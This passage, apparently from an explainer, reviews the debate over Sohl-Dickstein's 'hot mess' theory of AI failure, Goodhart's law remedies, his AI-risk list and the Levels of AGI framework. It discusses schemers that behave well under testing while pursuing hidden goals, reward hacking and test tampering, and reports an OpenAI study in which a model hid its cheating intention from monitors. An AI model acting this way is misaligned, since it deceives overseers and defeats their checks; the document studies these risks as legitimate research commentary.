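RobertM answered with an argument from Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet developers build them, because training does not draw systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that almost every useful property of a dynamical system takes hard work to produce. But then his argument applies equally to having the right goal, so it doesn't show whether training will produce a reliable optimizer before or after it produces a system with the goal its developers intended.

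RobertM adds that AI companies are already working hard to make systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replied that they are trying to reduce total error, with no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. A model trained to perfection would be a perfect optimizer of its training objective, so in his view the dispute concerns the errors that remain in a powerful but imperfect model. His reply answers the charge that he expects AI to remain incompetent, but it doesn't show that training doesn't change the balance between bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues cite research on training methods that reduce variance by concentrating a model's probability on its better answers, although they still found high variance in models trained to reason.

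Their second reason is that random errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. They do, but consistent errors also accumulate, and in the simplest case they do so faster. Suppose each step a walker takes adds a random deviation with a variance of 1 and a constant drift of 0.05 to the left. After 100 steps, the variance is 100 and the squared bias is (100 × 0.05)² = 25. After 400 steps both are 400, and after 1,600 steps the variance is 1,600 and the squared bias is 6,400. Variance therefore dominates long tasks only under further conditions, such as later steps amplifying small early differences or the model correcting its consistent errors better than its random ones.

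### What inconsistent errors imply about misalignment

Much of the dispute has been about the name of the measure, which the first version of the paper called simply "incoherence". RobertM argued that readers would take the word in its everyday sense. He noted that a model with tiny errors that were mostly variance would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the example of the broken model.

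One of the paper's authors also conceded, in a comment on the critique, that the term had caused confusion. The experiments measured whether a model's errors agree across separate attempts, not how many errors it makes or whether its mistakes within a single attempt fit together. An AI that chose a different wrong goal in each run and pursued it skilfully to the end would have high error-incoherence. The same author agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

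The authors then changed the term to "error-incoherence" and revised the blog post. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original, which he said they had written too hastily. It had said that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence". The revised post says only that scale does not imply more coherent errors, and it calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures. It keeps an example of such a failure, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. The paper's abstract still predicts that AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

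RobertM thinks the experiments do not support any conclusion of this kind about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein points to scaling laws, which describe how a model's total error falls steadily as it grows. These laws have often held from toy systems up to highly capable ones, and he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. That preference is reasonable when there is a steady trend to extend, but here the direction of the trend changes with the difficulty of the question, the model family and the choice of measure.

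RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about schemers, AI systems that behave well under testing while secretly pursuing another goal. RobertM says the paper rules them out by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer fits the framework because it would consistently bring about an outcome we do not want, which is bias. That is right about a schemer once it acts on its secret goal. During a test, however, it would try to answer correctly and its remaining mistakes would be ordinary ones, so high error-incoherence on science questions would not be evidence against its existence.

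Johnston offers a more modest defence. The traditional argument for catastrophe assumes that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its intended goal does. Such a model should fail consistently, like a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. If capable models mostly fail inconsistently, the assumption becomes somewhat less likely. Johnston considers the paper extremely weak evidence for this, but welcomes the attempt to study it.

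Even this defence applies only to goals that developers did not train for. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had sound objectives. They expect that if developers train a very capable model on the wrong objective, that mistake will come to cause most of its errors as other sources of error shrink.

### Newer models and longer tasks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of rapid progress in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Models that were much more accurate still gave different results from run to run, did worse when instructions were rephrased, and often failed to predict when they would succeed. This supports the claim that scale alone will not eliminate inconsistent errors, but not the claim that they make up a growing share of all errors.

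On some tasks, models often repeat the same errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to follow tangled paths and report a sequence of eight colours. Each model saw 300 images three times. When two runs failed on the same image, they gave identical wrong sequences 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. With so many possible sequences, chance can't explain this agreement. Hägele and colleagues also cite research showing that larger models increasingly share the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. These findings suggest that the share of inconsistent errors depends heavily on the task. They don't suggest a hidden goal, since a model that misreads a crossing has a fault in its perception.

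AI can finish increasingly long tasks, which raises a different challenge to the theory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models have far longer horizons. One commenter on RobertM's critique found it absurd to suggest that agents become less coherent as they become more capable while the whole industry competes to lengthen time horizons.

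A longer time horizon does show that models are getting better at carrying out long plans. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. But the time horizon depends on how often a model succeeds, not on whether it fails the same tasks in every run. Suppose two models each complete half of all four-hour tasks, so both have a time horizon of four hours. One succeeds on the same half in every run, which gives it an error-incoherence of 0 when each task is scored as pass or fail. The other has an even chance on every task, which gives it an error-incoherence of 0.5.

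## Over-optimized proxies, other AI risks and levels of AGI

The hot mess theory concerns goals that an AI system might pursue by itself. People can also give an AI system a poor target, and a system that hits it very efficiently may do more harm than a clumsy one. Sohl-Dickstein described this problem in November 2022, four months before he proposed the theory, in an essay about proxies, the measurable targets that people pursue in place of the goals they care about.

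### When a better score means a worse result

While studying monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments rely on them for control. Goodhart's law, as it is usually stated today, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Sohl-Dickstein proposed a strong version of the law, in which optimizing a proxy too effectively makes results on the real goal worse, often worse than if people had done nothing.

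Sohl-Dickstein took the idea from overfitting in machine learning. A researcher who wants a model to label new photos correctly has to train it on other photos. At first the model gets better at labeling both sets. Then it begins to learn quirks of the training photos, and its accuracy on new photos stalls and often declines while its training score keeps rising.

His main social example is standardized testing. Legislators want children to learn, and they judge schools by test results. Schools then teach pupils to answer the kinds of questions on the test, at the expense of the skills the test was meant to measure.

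An imaginary school illustrates the difference between the two laws. It spends x hours a week on test preparation, which raises test scores by x points. Under the strong version, learning changes by x − x²/8.

| Hours of preparation (x) | Gain in test score | Gain in learning, original law | Gain in learning, strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
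| 12 | 12 | 2 | −6 |

Four hours of preparation is best in both cases. Under the original law, any more is wasted. Under the strong version, eight hours cancels the benefit and twelve leaves pupils knowing less than if the school had ignored the test. An inspector who saw only test scores would think the school was still improving.

### Remedies borrowed from machine learning

If failing institutions resemble overfitted models, the same remedies might help both. Sohl-Dickstein discussed six remedies for overfitting and gave social equivalents, not all of which he meant as serious proposals.

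The most familiar remedy is to choose a proxy closer to the goal. Researchers collect training examples that resemble the situations their model will face, and legislators can rewrite laws and incentives. A school system might replace multiple-choice questions with essays and practical work. A better proxy may only postpone the damage. If the 8 in the school's formula becomes 16, learning reaches a maximum of 4 instead of 2, but it still falls below zero after 16 hours.

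Regularization adds a penalty for extreme solutions. Researchers often penalize the squared size of a model's parameters, which discourages odd behaviour without anyone having to identify it in advance. Sohl-Dickstein suggests similar penalties outside machine learning, such as a small charge for each email or court fees that grow with the square of the number of lawsuits an organization files. If one lawsuit cost $10, a hundred would cost $100,000. But these penalties apply to anything unusual, so a charity with a hundred sound cases would pay as much as a company that filed a hundred to intimidate critics.

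Adding noise makes it less rewarding to over-optimize a proxy. In machine learning, researchers do this by randomly disturbing a model's inputs or parameters during training. Sohl-Dickstein proposes that selective schools rank their applicants and then draw lots, with each applicant's chance proportional to 1/(k + rank), where k is roughly the number of top candidates. If k is 10, the applicant ranked first is only 9% more likely to win a draw than the one ranked second, but more than five times as likely as the one ranked fiftieth, so polishing an application to gain one place is hardly worth the trouble. The drawback is that the school would turn away some of its best applicants.

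He considers early stopping the most effective protection against severe overfitting. During training, researchers test the model on examples they don't train it on, and stop when those results begin to decline. His equivalents for society include suspending trading when share prices swing too widely and banning press coverage for 48 hours before an election. But the press ban starts at a fixed time, whether or not results on the real goal have begun to decline. Schools could follow the method more closely by occasionally setting a different kind of exam and cutting back test preparation if those results fell. This would work only until schools began preparing for the second exam too.

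The remaining remedies are to limit a model's capacity or to increase it enormously. Sohl-Dickstein fitted three models to the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters produced a smooth curve that passed near the points but not through all of them. The model with 10,000 parameters passed through every point and stayed smooth in between. The model with 10 parameters had just enough to pass through every point, and could do so only with a curve that swung wildly everywhere else.

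Caps on campaign spending, the size of lobbying firms or the computing power used to train AI would limit capacity, but they would also restrict useful work. Increasing capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning, but Sohl-Dickstein calls it a terrible idea to make society's institutions blindly better at pursuing the wrong goals. One of his examples of increasing capacity in society is opening every database to the public and putting cameras in every building so that everyone can trust everyone else, which he considers dystopian. He adds that greater capacity may not reassure people worried about a very powerful AI with the wrong goal.

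### Does over-optimization always do harm?

Sohl-Dickstein describes the strong version of Goodhart's law as extremely general, but it holds only under certain conditions. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online forum post, calls it "surprisingly non-trivial" to build a model in which optimizing a nearly correct proxy does worse than not optimizing at all.

Suppose a company hires the applicant with the highest test score. Each score is the applicant's ability plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top scorer has usually been lucky, but a larger pool still produces a better employee on average. Now suppose one applicant in a hundred has stolen the answers and outscores every honest applicant. These cheats are as able as anyone else on average. The table shows the average ability of the person hired, in points above the average applicant.

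| Applicants | Bell-curve errors only | One applicant in 100 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 0.0 |

The cheats are a simple stand-in for heavy-tailed error, in which extreme errors are far more common than on a bell curve. With enough applicants, the company is almost certain to hire a cheat and gain nothing from its search, but it does no worse than if it had picked someone at random. It would do worse only if high scores went together with something harmful, as they would if people who cheat on tests also steal from their employers.

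In a related footnote, Sohl-Dickstein writes that selecting the highest score explains why a proxy and a goal diverge, but not why performance on the goal gets worse in absolute terms. He suggests that one cause is model capacity that closely matches the task, as in the model with 10 parameters, but says that researchers' understanding is incomplete.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* distinguishes at least four mechanisms and notes that their importance depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. Overfitting is a poor model for some of them, because job applicants who find out how a company marks its test will change how they prepare, while training photos stay the same whatever model is trained on them. The strong version of Goodhart's law is therefore better seen as a common danger than as a law.

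### Wrong objectives and the hot mess theory

The 2022 essay includes the example of an AI that turns the solar system into paperclips. A few months later, Sohl-Dickstein argued that a real AI would probably be too incoherent to pursue one goal so single-mindedly. The two positions are compatible if the persistence comes from people. A company can keep using AI to raise the same flawed number for years, even if each system it uses is incoherent.

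Training can also make an AI's errors consistent. Hägele and colleagues point out that bias, the recurring part of a model's error, has two sources:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

Here bias_mesa is how far the model's average behaviour departs from its training objective, and bias_spec is how far that objective departs from the one its developers intended. Suppose an archer's target hangs 3 cm too far to the left, and a beginner's arrows land on average another 7 cm to the left. The table shows how practice might change where the arrows land.

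| Archer | bias_mesa | bias_spec | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 7 | 3 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Skilled | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Perfect | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Training on a poor objective can remove a model's other errors while leaving those the objective causes. If very capable models follow this pattern, as Hägele and colleagues fear, their errors will become more consistent as they improve, the opposite of what the hot mess theory predicts. This is why the paper gives more weight to research on goal misspecification (training a system towards an objective that differs from the intended one) and reward hacking (scoring well on the training objective in ways its designers did not intend).

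Accepting that means accepting much, but not all, of the four-step argument for disaster, whose defenders expect almost any objective to omit something important. For example, an AI that always tampers with its tests to get a better mark has a large bias_spec, but it may have no plans beyond the test.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately created a misdirected objective by penalizing a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. Innocent-looking reasoning was the proxy, and improving it did not make the model honest. This supports the concern that a flawed objective pushes behaviour in a particular direction, but it doesn't show that such errors come to dominate as models improve. Testing that would require giving weaker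 and stronger models the same tasks many times and comparing how much of their error came from the objective.

### A list of risks that arrive together

In September 2023, in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, Sohl-Dickstein set out his wider fears about AI, while stressing that he expected it to do far more good than harm. His main concerns were:

- Manipulation: AI could generate text, sound and video to suit one person's weaknesses, for advertisers, political campaigns or addictive apps.
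- Autonomous weapons: nobody could prove who had sent them, and governments might start wars more readily if none of their own citizens would die.
- Job loss: AI will do most of the work people do now, probably causing mass unemployment and social disruption.
- Surveillance: a government could monitor all communications and model each person's likely motives, which would expose any organized opposition.
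- Failing institutions: many institutions work only because people pursue proxies inefficiently. An election, for instance, may stop producing good leaders once candidates become too good at winning votes.
- Concentrated power: the quirks and interests of a few people who control the best AI could shape everyone else's lives. His examples of such groups included the leaders of Anthropic, which he later joined.
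- Loss of control: people could hand over one decision after another until they were passengers in a society run by AI. He was not sure this would be a dystopia.

Sohl-Dickstein treats superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal as a separate risk that is unlikely but potentially severe. He suspects that it attracts technical researchers because it is the only AI risk that looks solvable through hard thinking and good research, while the others are at least as social and political as they are technical.

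Sohl-Dickstein expects versions of many of these scenarios to happen at once, so he asks readers not to treat them as competing. AI makes almost everything more efficient, so it could strain many institutions in the same few years, and each failure would leave society less able to deal with the next. He therefore urges people who care mainly about extinction to work on nearer risks too. This argument depends on AI spreading through different institutions at similar speeds. If courts adopted it ten years after advertisers did, society would have more time to respond. He admits that most scenarios of AI risk, presumably including his own, rest on untested verbal arguments.

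### Shorter timelines and advice to researchers

In the same list, Sohl-Dickstein forecast that AI with broadly human-level abilities would take more than 4 years and less than 40, which means it would arrive between 2027 and 2063. In an August 2025 talk of advice to young scientists, he estimated that machines would be able to do researchers' intellectual work in roughly two to five years, which is at the early end of that range. He gave the talk again at an ICLR workshop in April 2026.

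Much of Sohl-Dickstein's advice follows from the forecast. A researcher might work hard for two years on something that a newer model could have helped her finish in three days if she had waited. He therefore recommends fast, ambitious collaborations, and projects that become more valuable as computing power and machine intelligence grow. He also tells researchers to ask how many other people are doing the same thing. If everyone immediately likes an idea, ten other groups are probably working on it already. He had met a student who expected human-level AI in three years but planned to finish a PhD in two, take a postdoctoral job and then look for a faculty position. He advised acting on such a belief or no longer claiming to hold it.

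Researchers who follow this advice risk giving up slow, exploratory work because of a forecast that may be wrong. Sohl-Dickstein himself finds it horrifying that his reasoning discourages open-ended exploration.

He also described early, then unpublished work in which he and his colleagues found that organizations of AI agents were more capable than single agents but generally less aligned. These results bear on his 2023 suggestion that developers might do better to combine many models than to make single models more powerful.

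When a listener asked what counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), Sohl-Dickstein compared the question to asking when people first built a flying machine. A glider flew 100 metres in 1901, a powered machine flew for 59 seconds in 1903, and by 1905 a controlled flight had lasted 38 minutes. Nobody now cares which of these qualified, and he thought the definition of AGI would soon matter as little. He did see "nuance at the cusp", and for that he referred the audience to a framework he had coauthored.

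### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed rating AI systems on performance and generality instead of asking only whether a system is an AGI. Performance is rated by comparing the system with people. Generality is either narrow, for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. The ratings don't depend on how a system works or whether it is conscious. The table lists the levels above ordinary software, with some of the ratings from the time.

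| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems, 2023 | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
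| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its writing is judged against that of literate adults. A general system can perform above its overall level on some tasks. These ratings are now of historical interest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose systems match or exceed experts on a wide range of benchmarks, though their abilities still vary greatly from task to task.

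Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, on a scale that runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Greater capability makes more independent uses possible, but people still choose how to use a system, and that choice affects the risk. Someone who asks a language model to summarize documents is using it as a consultant and may trust it too much. Someone who lets a more capable system run their affairs unsupervised is using it as an agent, for which the framework also lists the risks of misalignment and concentration of power. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to require at least a Virtuoso AGI.

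The framework only partly fits the hot mess theory. Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to reduce the risk of tasks going wrong, and they associate extreme risks mostly with the top two levels, where an AI might deceive its operators to achieve a misspecified goal. Sohl-Dickstein considers such deception unlikely, and his theory predicts that erratic failures will remain important in very capable systems.

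One criticism of the *Levels of AGI* framework is that it has only two degrees of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five instead, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. *Levels of AGI* also proposes no benchmark and does not specify what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general, although it suggests the share would be very high. Without that number, two people could test the same system and assign it different levels.

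Later proposals try to make the measurement more exact. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores each system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that the 2023 autonomy levels describe how people deploy a system, and instead measures how much the system acts on its own initiative.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind follow-up to *Levels of AGI* and shares three authors with it. It divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The results would show what percentage of people a system outperforms in each faculty. There is no single overall grade, so strength in one faculty cannot hide weakness in another.

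Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, and they treat this variation as a source of uncertainty in its scores. Under the hot mess theory, the variation is a property of the system that researchers should measure directly.
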